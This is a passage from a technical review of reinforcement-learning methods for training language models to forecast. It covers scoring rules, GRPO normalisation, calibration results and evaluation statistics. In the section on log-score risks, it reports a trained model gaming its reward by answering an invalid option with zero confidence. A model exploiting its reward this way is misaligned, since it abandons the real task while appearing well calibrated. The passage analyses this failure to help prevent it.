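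The fall from 40% to 4% is far too large to be chance and supports the explanation that the weak reward discourages guessing. The effect on the scores should be small. If the model now guesses on an extra 36% of samples and is right 5% of the time, accuracy rises by 1.8 percentage points, or about four of the 207 validation questions. The Brier score rises by 0.0009, so it could look unchanged. The larger benefit may come during training, when the model can learn from a lucky guess on a hard question. A correct answer given a probability of 5% earns 0.0975 under the Brier reward and 1.0975 under the combined one.

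The extra point also makes the reward noisier. At a stated probability of 20%, the gap in reward between a right and a wrong answer grows from 0.4 to 1.4, while the expected penalty for misstating the probability stays the same. Luck therefore accounts for more of the difference in reward between responses, which could make calibration harder to learn. The equal Brier scores suggest that this caused no visible harm on a dataset of this size.

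In the final training run, a response also loses a point if the program can't extract an answer and a probability from it. The score for the 2,000 yes/no questions in the training mix is just the ordinary Brier score with its sign reversed. It doesn't need an extra point for accuracy because the question fixes the event, so the model can't choose one that is certain not to happen.

### Why the log score is risky here

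Damani and colleagues prove that not every proper scoring rule can replace the Brier score when the model chooses its own answer.

Suppose the reward is a bonus λ for a correct answer minus a penalty S, which depends on the stated probability and on whether the answer was right. A proper rule ensures that the model does best by stating its true probability p. For the model also to prefer likelier answers, the bonus must satisfy

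λ ≥ S(p, right) − S(p, wrong) for every p.

The right-hand side is positive at low probabilities, because someone who says 1% loses more points if the answer is right than if it is wrong. Under the Brier score it equals (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of one point is just enough. Chandak and colleagues use the same formula with a bonus of two as their combined reward.

Under the log score, the right-hand side is ln((1 − p)/p). This is 4.6 when p is 1% and grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no fixed bonus is large enough for every p.

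If a correct answer earns a bonus of one point, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right scores about −0.19 on average, because the bonus is worth 0.5 on average and the log score is ln 0.5 = −0.69 whether the answer is right or wrong. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0, since it earns no bonus and no penalty. The honest answer scores better on average only when its chance of being right exceeds about 65%.

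The following table gives the average reward for an honest forecast. In every column, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

| Chance of being right | Squared error only | Free-form Brier | Accuracy + free-form Brier | Accuracy + log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.0475 | 0.0025 | 0.0525 | −0.15 |
| 20% | −0.16 | 0.04 | 0.24 | −0.30 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.19 |
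| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 1.71 | 0.57 |

Damani and colleagues tested the prediction with a guessing game. Each of five options has a hidden probability, and the model gets zero to five past draws before it predicts the next one. It may also answer −1, an invalid option, with zero confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 such games. With the Brier-based reward, it predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly and had an ECE of 0.02. With the log-based reward, it answered −1 almost every time, with 0% accuracy and perfect calibration.

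This collapse did not happen when Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that come with paragraphs to read. The log-trained model was only slightly worse than the Brier-trained one, with 59.5% accuracy against 62.1% and an ECE of 0.07 against 0.03. They suspect that the collapse depends on the data and the size of the model. The break-even point of 65% offers a partial explanation. Many HotpotQA answers are likely enough to be correct that an honest attempt scores better than giving up, and nothing in the questions prompts the model to give up. Open-ended forecasting is closer to the guessing game, since most best guesses are well below 65% and models already answer "Unknown" without being prompted.

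Limiting the stated probabilities would cap the penalty. With a floor of 0.1%, penalties could differ by at most 6.9, so a bonus of seven points would restore the right incentive. But the reward would then depend mostly on whether the answer was right, so the model would probably learn calibration more slowly.

### Five proper rules on yes/no questions

On yes/no questions the model can't choose the event, so the log score is safe to use, and *Future-as-Label* used it for training. Several of the same researchers, joined by Philip Tetlock, later tested whether the choice of scoring rule matters. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), they trained gpt-oss-120b five times with the same data and settings, changing only the reward.

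The dataset has 8,041 questions made from news between July 2024 and January 2026, with 7,076 for training and 965 for testing. The questions are about events 7 to 90 days ahead, and 28.5% of the test questions resolved yes. Each training run had 200 steps of 32 questions, slightly less than one pass through the training set, with eight responses per question.

All five rules reward honest forecasts, but they differ in which mistakes they penalise most. A yes/no forecast matters to an imagined user when it falls on the wrong side of the threshold at which that user would act, and the rules weight these thresholds differently. The Brier score weights them all equally. Beta(2,8) gives most weight to low thresholds, around 20%, and Beta(8,8) to those near 50%. The log score heavily weights thresholds close to 0% and 100%. The spherical score divides the probability p given to the true outcome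 by √(p² + (1 − p)²), and its penalties are bounded.

The researchers sampled five forecasts for each test question and pooled them. AUC in the table below is the chance that an event that happened received a higher probability than one that did not, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Training reward | Brier (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | ECE | AUC | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
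| None (untrained) | 0.186 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Log | 0.165 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

A constant forecast of 28.5% would have a Brier score of 0.204. Training with every rule improved on the untrained model, and the gain from the Brier reward was 0.021 (95% interval: 0.012 to 0.031). The differences between the rules are much smaller. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the Brier training with three random seeds, the scores ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682. That range is wider than the gap between the best four rules in the table, so their order could easily change in another run. Averaged over three seeds each, the log reward did slightly better than the Brier reward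 on the Brier score, with 0.1651 against 0.1662.

The log-trained models' advantage over the Brier-trained models in calibration looks more solid, with an average ECE of 0.043 against 0.066, although one of the three log runs was no better than the Brier runs. Beta(8,8) did worst, and this is the clearest result. It rewards the model little for distinguishing a 5% chance from a 15% one, a distinction that matters when most answers in the set are no.

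#### Bias, information and noise

Turtel and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate how much of each gain came from changes in bias, information and noise. Bias is a consistent tendency to forecast too high or too low. Information is the part of the variation between forecasts that tracks what happens, and noise is the rest. The table gives each contribution as a percentage of the untrained model's estimated Brier score, with a minus sign where the component got worse.

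| Training reward | Bias | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

Lower bias contributes most to the gain under all five rules, though only narrowly for Beta(8,8). The trained models also give low probabilities much more often than the untrained one, so much of what they learned may be that most of the events in these questions don't happen. That is useful to know, but it is partly specific to the question set. The training and test questions have almost the same share of yes answers, and the gain could shrink on a set where yes is more common.

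The difference between the log and Brier rewards persisted across three seeds. Brier training gave the models more information but left more noise, and the two effects seem to cancel out in the AUC, which averaged 0.7395 for both rewards. Anyone who can run a model several times may prefer the Brier reward, because combining forecasts removes noise. In the main comparison, taking the median of five forecasts lowered the Brier-trained model's score from 0.165 to 0.161 and the log-trained model's from 0.165 to 0.163. These differences are only a few thousandths and come from one run each, so they are weak evidence of an advantage for the Brier reward.

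The length of the responses is harder to explain. Beta(8,8) produced responses seven times as long as the spherical score did, yet its forecasts were worse. The runs therefore used different amounts of computation for the same number of steps. The researchers also tested only one base model. They did not tune the settings for each rule, so a rule that did badly here might do better with a different learning rate.

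No other rule clearly beat the Brier score, which is reassuring for its use in OpenForesight, but the results don't show which rule is best for free-text answers. The spherical score and both beta rules meet Damani and colleagues' condition with a bonus of one point, so they could replace the Brier score in OpenForesight.

### More than one guess

A single answer with a single probability leaves out what a forecaster may know about other possible answers. Suppose two forecasters both give Svyrydenko 50%, but one gives a particular rival 45% and the other has no idea who else might be chosen. If both report only their best guess, they get the same score. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that giving every other answer zero probability is not strictly correct, and that forecasters should ideally report all their guesses.

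*FutureSim*, which shares several authors with OpenForesight, tests agents by letting them name up to five outcomes of their own for each open-ended question, with probabilities that total at most 100%. A judging model compares each outcome with the true answer. The score is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors over the named outcomes and the true one. With a single guess, this reduces to the free-form Brier score.

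Suppose an agent gives candidates A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 30% and 10%, and leaves 10% for anyone else:

| Who is appointed | Score with three guesses | Score with A at 50% only |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| C | −0.15 | −0.25 |
| Someone else | −0.35 | −0.25 |

If the agent's probabilities are correct, its expected score is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.35 with three guesses and 0.5² = 0.25 with one. Naming more candidates raises the expected score, but the signal is still weak because each extra guess at 5% adds only 0.0025.

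The format is hard even for strong models. On 330 questions about events from January to March 2026, the best agent, which used GPT-5.5, had the right answer as its top guess 25% of the time. In 27% of its wrong final forecasts, it gave its top answer a probability of at least 50%. Several open models scored below zero, so they would have done better by not forecasting. DeepSeek V4 Pro often put probability on outcomes such as "no new appointment", which lowered its score. This may reflect the questions, which assume that something will happen, as much as the model.

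Scoring a full set of probabilities is simpler when a question lists its outcomes, as in Forecast-Dojo. Ye and colleagues match the labels exactly, so they need no judge. A forecast that spreads probability evenly over K outcomes has an original Brier score of 1 − 1/K, or 0.75 for four outcomes, which serves as a reference point. An open-ended question has no equivalent reference point because the number of possible outcomes is unknown.

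#### Training a model to give several answers

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give three different answers in one response, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the three confidences. One of their tasks is similar to forecasting, though they did not train on forecasting questions. It uses HotpotQA questions with some of the necessary paragraphs removed. Each question has one right answer, but the remaining paragraphs often don't contain enough evidence to find it.

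On this task, the three answers included the correct answer for 27% of the questions. Three separate responses from a model trained to give one answer included it for 22% and used almost three times as many tokens. The first answer was about as accurate under both methods, at 19% and 17%.

However, calibration got worse. The ECE of the top answer was 0.31 for the model trained to give several answers and 0.13 for the model trained to give one. Puri and colleagues found that the multi-answer model's confidences tend to add up to 100%, as if the correct answer had to be among its three. The correct answer is among them only 27% of the time, so the total should usually be much lower. Training did not fix this, although the reward penalises it. Open-ended forecasting would probably have the same problem, because the correct answer is often missing from the model's answers.

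*Beyond Sharpening* (2026), which is about reasoning problems in general, takes the probabilities from repeated sampling instead. Suppose a model can't tell two kinds of problem apart, and the answer is A in 70% of cases and B in 30%. *Beyond Sharpening* proposes training the model to answer A and B in those same proportions. The free-form Brier score would instead push every response towards A, with a stated probability of 70%, and B would gradually disappear from the samples. Keeping B among the samples could help a forecaster notice later evidence for it. However, eight responses can express a probability only in steps of 12.5%, and measuring a 5% chance would take many more.

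## Updating the model from outcomes

Once every forecast has a score, the training procedure uses the scores to update the model's weights. Researchers first used imitation, then comparisons between pairs of forecasts, and now mostly use reinforcement learning.

### Imitating the better forecasts

In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), Danny Halawi and others had a language model write eight forecasts, with reasoning, for each question. They kept only the forecasts with a better Brier score than the human crowd's and trained the model to reproduce them. They left the detailed instructions on how to reason out of the training examples, so the model had to learn to reason that way without them.

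Using outcomes to select forecasts that beat the crowd encourages overconfidence. If the crowd gives an event a 70% chance and it happens, every forecast above 70% beats the crowd's, and a 99% forecast beats it by more than an 80% forecast does. Halawi and others therefore discarded forecasts more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's and averaged the rest with it. In this example, they would discard the 99% forecast and change the 80% forecast to 75%. This method can't be used on questions generated from news, because they have no crowd forecast.

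Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025), in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, needed only the outcomes to rank their models' forecasts. The models produced pairs of forecasts for each question, each with its own reasoning, and the forecast closer to the outcome ranked higher. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) then made the higher-ranked response more likely relative to the other. Two models with 14 billion parameters became 7% to 10% more accurate, making them as accurate as the much larger GPT-4o. The gain was similar compared with a control model trained on pairs with randomised labels, so it came from the outcomes and not from extra practice at writing forecasts.

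A ranked pair records which forecast was closer to the outcome, but not by how much. If an event has an 80% chance of happening, a forecast of 100% will be closer than a forecast of 80% four times out of five. A proper scoring rule offsets this by heavily penalising the 100% forecast the fifth time, but a ranking counts it as just one loss against four wins. DPO limits the resulting overconfidence by keeping the model close to its original version.

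### Reinforcement learning on market questions

In May 2025, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues used the score itself as the reward in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 10,000 yes/no questions from Polymarket. For each question, they picked a random date between its opening and scheduled close and gave the model news headlines from before that date.

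The reward was the Brier score with its sign reversed. A response without a readable probability received a reward of −1, the same as a wrong forecast made with complete certainty. In testing, such a response counted as a forecast of 50%, which has a Brier score of 0.25, so that formatting errors would not dominate the comparison between models.

The researchers trained the model on each question once, in date order. A second pass caused severe overfitting because the model had already learned the outcomes. In another experiment, they added about 100,000 automatically generated questions. Training at this scale sometimes broke down, and the model's responses switched between English and Chinese or degenerated into fragments. The researchers added penalties for stray foreign text, gibberish and missing explanations, which reduced but did not eliminate these faults.

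The test set had 1,265 Polymarket questions, all with forecast dates after the last training question had resolved. Both trained models in the table used the larger training set.

| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained with a modified GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| Trained with ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
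| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

ReMax, a method related to GRPO, subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward from each reward. The ReMax model's lead over o1 is statistically significant, but combining seven forecasts removes noise, so training may not explain the whole lead. The modified GRPO model's lead is almost as large but falls just short of significance.

The ReMax model and o1 were both far less accurate than the market, but simulated bets against it made money. Turtel and colleagues had each model buy one share per question, on whichever side its forecast implied was underpriced, at the last quoted price plus one cent. The ReMax model made $52 on bets costing $433, and o1 made $39. Nearly all of the ReMax model's profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. A forecaster can be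 less accurate than the market overall and still identify some questions that the market has mispriced. However, real trades might not have gone through at the last quoted price.

With standard GRPO and no extra penalties, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. For instance, it gave a 0% chance to Donald Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference. Removing one step from the GRPO calculation, the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, reduced the share of these extreme forecasts to 7.9%. Some extreme forecasts are justified because many Polymarket events are close to certain, but the size of the drop suggested that the division was making the model overconfident.

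### One step of GRPO

Suppose the question is whether Ukraine's parliament will confirm a new prime minister by 31 July. The model writes four responses with different forecasts, and parliament does confirm a new prime minister by that date. The four responses' rewards average −0.225, with a standard deviation of 0.245.

| Forecast | Reward | Reward minus the mean | Then divided by the standard deviation |
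|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.01 | +0.215 | +0.88 |
| 70% | −0.09 | +0.135 | +0.55 |
| 60% | −0.16 | +0.065 | +0.26 |
| 20% | −0.64 | −0.415 | −1.69 |

The last column is the advantage in standard GRPO, and the column before it is the advantage in the modified version. The procedure changes the weights in the direction

Σ A_i ∇ log π(response i),

where A_i is the advantage of response i and π is the probability that the model would write it. A positive advantage makes every token in the response more likely, and a negative one makes every token less likely. Tokens in the reasoning get the same advantage as the final number, because GRPO has no means of telling which part of a response helped.

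Two mechanisms keep each update from changing the model too much. The first limits how much each token's probability can change. In the training of OpenForecaster-8B, the update stops pushing up a token's probability in a good response once it has risen by 28%, and stops pushing it down in a bad response once it has fallen by 20%. The second is a small penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

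If all four forecasts had been the same, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question. If the event had not happened, the 20% forecast would have earned the highest reward and the update would have made that forecast more likely instead. One outcome can't show which forecast was best, so the method relies on the average over many questions.

The division gives each question a similar influence on the model, however far apart its rewards are. This does little harm in mathematics, where a question always has the same answer and the division changes only the question's weight. In forecasting, similar situations sometimes end in yes and sometimes in no, and the rewards are more spread out after one outcome than the other.

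### Why the division breaks a proper score

In this example, a kind of event has a true probability of 80%, and two responses forecast 78% and 82%. The table shows the advantage of the 82% forecast. The advantage of the 78% forecast is always the negative of this.

| Outcome | How often | Mean subtracted | Mean subtracted, then divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80% | +0.008 | +1 |
| No | 20% | −0.032 | −1 |
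| Average | | 0 | +0.6 |

When only the mean is subtracted, the higher forecast loses four times as much after a no as it gains after a yes, but a no is a quarter as common. The gains and losses cancel out, so training doesn't move the model away from 80%. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the gain and the loss the same size. The higher forecast then gains on average because yes is more common, and the model's forecasts drift upwards. Ranked pairs have the same fault, since dividing the advantages of two responses by their standard deviation leaves only +1 and −1.

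Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, analysed this effect for yes/no questions, and *AlphaBet* extends the analysis to questions with more outcomes. Let q_k be the true probability of outcome k, and σ_k the standard deviation of the rewards across responses when k happens. For large groups, the division has the same effect as replacing the true probabilities with a target proportional to

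q_k / σ_k.

For a yes/no question with true probability q and forecasts clustered around p, a small change in the forecast changes the Brier reward in proportion to 1 − p if the answer is yes and to p if it is no. The spreads σ_yes and σ_no have the same proportions, so

target odds = q/(1 − q) × p/(1 − p).

When q and p are both 0.8, the target odds are 4 × 4 = 16, a probability of about 94%. Once the forecasts rise to around 94%, the target odds become 4 × 16 = 64, a probability of about 98.5%. In principle this continues until the model gives the highest probability it can express. Forecasts for events with a true probability below 50% move towards zero instead.

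The target can start below the true probability and overshoot it later. If the forecasts start near 20% for an event with a true probability of 80%, the target odds are about 4 × ¼ = 1, or 50%. The target reaches 80% when the forecasts reach 50%, and overshoots as they rise further. With more than two outcomes, the division can sharpen the forecast, flatten it or shift probability from one outcome to another.

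A different proper score would not help. Under a proper score, forecasting the true probability p gives the best expected score, so the effects of a small change from that forecast must cancel on average. Any smooth proper score must therefore change p/(1 − p) times as fast after a no as after a yes. The division removes exactly this ratio, so the log score leads to the same formula as the Brier score.

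Subtracting the mean reward shrinks the average update but doesn't change its direction. *AlphaBet* proves that it multiplies the average update by 1 − 1/G, where G is the number of responses in the group. The factor is less than one because each response's own reward is part of the mean. With eight responses, the average update is seven eighths as large, and the target is still 80%.

The argument also applies to free-text answers when every response in the group gives the same name. If the name is correct, every response earns the same extra point, which cancels when the mean is subtracted, so the rewards differ only because of the stated probabilities. Most answers to hard questions have less than a 50% chance of being right, so the division would push the model's confidence in them towards zero.

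Chandak and colleagues left the division out when they trained OpenForecaster-8B, but they say they did so to keep training stable when rewards differ very little, which is a separate problem. The forecasts of 78% and 82% are almost equally good and earn almost the same reward, yet the division gives them advantages as large as if their rewards were far apart.

### Testing GRPO with and without the division

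Bereket and Leskovec first tested the effect on 10,000 artificial yes/no questions in 20 categories, each with its own randomly chosen true probability. In place of a language model, they used a table of adjustable weights that picked one of 99 probabilities, from 1% to 99%, for each category. They then trained a language model, Qwen3-4B, on results from experiments that used CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, to turn down one gene at a time. The model had to give the probability that turning down a particular gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in the cell.

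The researchers used the log score as the reward and compared GRPO with RLOO and PPO. From each response's reward, RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other responses to the same question, and PPO subtracts a second model's estimate of the expected reward. AUC again measures discrimination.

| Method | Artificial questions: ECE | Artificial questions: AUC | CRISPR: ECE | CRISPR: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
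| GRPO with division | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

On the artificial questions, the forecasts went to 1% or 99%, as the formula predicts. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, such forecasts are off by 0.24 on average, almost exactly the measured ECE. Accuracy was 75% for all four methods, so monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

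The CRISPR result probably overstates the damage GRPO with division would do in careful use. Bereket and Leskovec evaluated it at the same late stage of training as the other methods, although its score on the validation questions had begun to fall early on. Stopping when that score was highest would have produced a less overconfident model, but one with less training.

The ablation in *AlphaBet* is closer to real forecasting. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air on Polymarket events with two rewards, each with and without the division. The table shows the results on the Forecast-Dojo test events after 39 training steps, with Brier scores on the original 0-to-2 scale.

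| Reward | Division | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Unusable forecasts out of 3,188 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Log | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log | No | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

The untrained model scored 0.731, so training with the division was worse than no training. Unusable responses, which get the worst possible score, account for about half of the gap between the two Brier runs but almost none of the gap between the log runs. Among usable forecasts, accuracy did not differ significantly in either pair. In a Murphy decomposition, most of the deterioration came from reliability, because the model had become overconfident, and little came from resolution, because it could still tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones.

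### How OpenForecaster-8B was trained

Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in steps of 256 questions. The model wrote eight responses of up to 8,192 tokens to each question, or 2,048 responses per step. Five passes through the data took about 1,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly five days on the eight they used. With all the experiments that led up to this run, the total was about 20,000 GPU-hours. Even that may be modest for the field, since 120 steps of *AlphaBet*'s search training, on a much larger model, take about 8,400 GPU-hours on newer chips.

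Training for five passes seems to contradict Turtel and colleagues' finding that a second pass causes severe overfitting. Neither group tested the other's setting, so the reason for the discrepancy is unclear. One difference is that Turtel and colleagues used yes/no questions, whose single-bit answers a model can easily memorise, while OpenForesight has more than 50,000 answers, most of them different names.

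The training data consisted of OpenForesight's free-form questions and about 2,000 yes/no questions from Metaculus. In each pass through the data, the model trained on the free-form questions first and then on the yes/no questions, in separate batches. Shuffling them together would have put fewer than ten yes/no questions, on average, in each batch of 256. The researchers found separate batches crucial for good performance on yes/no questions.

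The size of the rewards may have contributed to this. A right and a wrong free-form answer, both given 20%, differ by 1.4 in reward, while forecasts of 60% and 70% on a yes/no question that resolves yes differ by only 0.07. Without division by the standard deviation, these differences carry over in full to the update, so the free-form questions in a mixed batch would outweigh the few yes/no ones. Putting the yes/no questions last also means the model trains on them just before each pass ends.

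#### Starting with another model's reasoning

Chandak and colleagues also tried imitation before reinforcement learning. For only $15, they had Grok-3-Mini, a stronger model from xAI, write forecasts with full reasoning for 10,000 questions made from Guardian articles from January to March 2025. They trained Qwen3-8B to reproduce these responses, which took about 40 GPU-hours, and then applied the same reinforcement learning as before.

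On the test set, the resulting model was more accurate than OpenForecaster-8B and almost perfectly calibrated, but its free-form Brier score, where higher is better, was slightly lower. The score also depends on how well a model separates its good answers from its bad ones. For a perfectly calibrated model, the average score is the average of its squared probabilities. A model that is right 30% of the time and assigns every answer 30% scores 0.09. If it instead assigns 10% to half its answers and 50% to the other half, and both figures are accurate, it scores 0.13 with the same accuracy. The imitation stage seems to have produced a model that was better at finding answers but worse at telling which ones were likely to be right.

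### Learning from each day's outcomes

All these methods train on events that have already happened. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on events that had not happened yet, so neither the models' weights nor the web could contain the outcomes.

Every day, the system generates about 2,000 yes/no questions from 72 websites and keeps 500 after balancing the topics. One example is whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F on 18 April. At 20:00, the model starts searching the web and makes four forecasts per question, and the system stores the full responses. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the outcomes, calculates the rewards from the Brier score and updates the model with GRPO.

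Over five days, the system could not retrieve an answer in time for about 36% of the questions, and it discards these. That leaves around 320 a day, so collecting as many questions as OpenForesight has would take more than five months. The discarded questions may also differ from the rest. Some have no answer because the event was postponed or cancelled, and for a question with a deadline that usually means the answer is no. Dropping these questions would make planned events look more likely to happen on schedule than they are.

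Han and colleagues trained three small models, with three to eight billion parameters, for eight days. They tested each day's version on the same 500 questions, all on one day. Accuracy, Brier score and ECE generally improved as training went on, and most subject areas benefited. The trained models also did better on multiple-choice and numerical questions, which were not part of their training.

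This shows that feedback is still useful when it arrives a day late, but not necessarily that the models learned to forecast world events. When questions are about narrow temperature ranges, a model can improve a lot by learning that the answer is usually no. The models could also find betting odds on the web, and training may have taught them to look up and copy those odds. Han and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and leave it for future work.

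### How much one outcome can teach

An outcome is a noisy substitute for a probability. If an event has a true chance of 80%, a forecast of 80% beats one of 70% by 0.05 on the Brier score when the event happens and loses by 0.15 when it doesn't. Its average lead is 0.01 per question, with a standard deviation of 0.08, so it takes about 250 similar questions for the lead to reach twice its standard error. When the forecasts are 20% and 80%, it takes only about seven, so training on outcomes should correct large errors quickly and small ones very slowly.

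In the thesis *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2025, published online in June 2026), Levy tested the effect of this noise using school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. Levy trained three versions of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The first earned more reward the closer it came to the true answer. The second was scored against the result of a weighted coin flip, with the true answer used as the probability. If the answer was 60, the model was scored against 100 with a 60% chance and against 0 otherwise. The third earned reward only for using the right format.

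After 512 problems, the model trained on true answers got about 75% right, and the one rewarded only for format got 67.5%. The models trained on coin flips averaged 65%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points across runs, so that training didn't help and may have made them worse. Levy also trained models on real resolved questions from Manifold and Metaculus, with access to old versions of Wikipedia articles, but these models ended up answering 50% to every question.

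These results are weaker evidence about training on outcomes than they seem. By the calculation above, 512 problems are too few to learn fine distinctions. Levy also kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which pushes answers above 50 towards 100 and those below 50 towards 0. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets this and accepts that it weakens the outcome-based results. However, the division doesn't obviously explain why the models settled on 50%. Once every response to a question gives the same forecast, GRPO has nothing to compare, so a model that drifts to 50% may get stuck there.

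Levy trained models on market prices instead of outcomes. Levy used the 512 Polymarket questions with the most trading, each with a short news summary, and rewarded models for matching the current price. The reward was negative cross-entropy, which is the average log score a forecast would get if the price were the true probability.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | −1.66 | −0.42 |
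| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | −0.98 | −0.31 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | −1.00 | −0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.62 | not trained |

All three small models outperformed Claude 3.5 Sonnet after a single training pass, which supports the idea that models learn much faster from a target without the randomness of individual outcomes. But the test also measured agreement with market prices, which the small models had been trained to predict and Claude had not. With longer news summaries, Claude improved much more than the small models did. A model trained on market prices also learns the market's mistakes, and the method can't be used with questions generated from news, which have outcomes but no prices.

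## Results on held-out forecasting questions

A model's reward can rise because it forecasts better or because it has learned patterns specific to its training questions. Researchers distinguish the two by testing the model on held-out questions, which they don't use to train it or to make any decisions about how to train it.

### OpenForecaster-8B's three tests

The main test of OpenForecaster-8B has 302 free-form questions that resolved between May and August 2025. Chandak and colleagues made them from articles in Al Jazeera English, Time, The Independent, Fox News and NDTV, none of which supplied training or validation questions. They did not look at any model's results on these questions until development was over. Each model answered every question three times. The researchers also ran two tests with questions from other sources.

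| Test set | Questions | Period in 2025 | Format | How OpenForecaster-8B did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenForesight test set | 302 | May to August | Free text | Better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b; more accurate than Qwen3-235B but slightly less than other large models |
| FutureX | 86 | July to August | Yes/no and multiple choice | Highest accuracy by a wide margin; Brier score close to the best |
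| Metaculus | 449 | 1 May to 18 November | Yes/no | Better than DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4-Maverick; well behind gpt-oss-120b |

*Curating the Future* summarises this by saying the model "matches much larger proprietary models". The word "proprietary" is misleading, since anyone can download the weights of gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1. But these models are many times larger, and an eight-billion-parameter model that matches them is much cheaper to run.

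On the main test, OpenForecaster-8B has a better Brier score than some larger models that are right more often. This can happen when the larger model is overconfident. A model that is right 35% of the time but always states 60% confidence has an expected free-form Brier score of 2 × 0.35 × 0.6 − 0.6² = 0.06, where higher is better. A model that is right 30% of the time and always states 30% scores 0.09. Chandak and colleagues trained their model on this score, while the larger models were only given instructions, so part of the lead comes from training in stating confidence.

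Testing on new outlets shows that the model did not just learn what Forbes or the Hindustan Times tends to report. The model could still have benefited from learning how language models write questions from articles, because the test questions were produced in much the same way. FutureX and Metaculus are better checks on that, but their results conflict. According to *OpenForecaster*, the researchers' summary of the work, the FutureX comparison covers only models released before April 2025. That rule would exclude gpt-oss-120b, which came out in August 2025 and did best on Metaculus.

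### What 302 questions can show

Suppose a model gets 30% of the 302 questions right. If the questions are a random sample of those the method could have produced, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 302) = 0.026, which gives a 95% interval of about five percentage points either way. Sampling three answers per question barely narrows this interval, because it reduces the randomness in the model's answers but not in the selection of questions.

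Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise, because only the questions that exactly one model gets right affect the difference. If these make up 15% of the set, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.15 / 302) = 0.022, and a lead needs to exceed roughly four percentage points to be convincing. A model that is "a bit behind" in accuracy may therefore not really be worse.

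The free-form Brier score has a similar problem. For a model that is right 30% of the time and assigns each answer a 30% probability, the 95% interval on its score is about ±0.03. If it instead assigns 10% on half the questions and 50% on the other half, and both probabilities are accurate, the interval widens to about ±0.04. Expected scores on questions this hard are around 0.1, so the interval covers a large part of the range in which models differ.

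The interval for accuracy is about ten points either way on the 86 FutureX questions and between four and five on the 449 Metaculus questions. These intervals cover only sampling error, not random variation in training or the choices people made when reviewing the questions by hand.

#### The decline from month to month

Chandak and colleagues expected forecasts to get worse for events further in the future. They split the test questions by resolution month (94 in May, 85 in June, 76 in July and 47 in August), and both accuracy and Brier scores declined gradually. The trained models beat their untrained versions in every month.

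The decline makes sense because the knowledge in a model's weights becomes more out of date for later questions, as Zhang and Stadie found for other models. Models don't have less to read for later questions, since the newest article available is always at least a month older than the resolution date. But with 47 questions, the 95% interval for an accuracy of 30% is ±13 points, and the interval for the difference between May and August is about ±16 points. The same decline in several models adds little evidence, because they all answered the same questions, and a hard set in August would lower all their scores.

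### Other models and more training data

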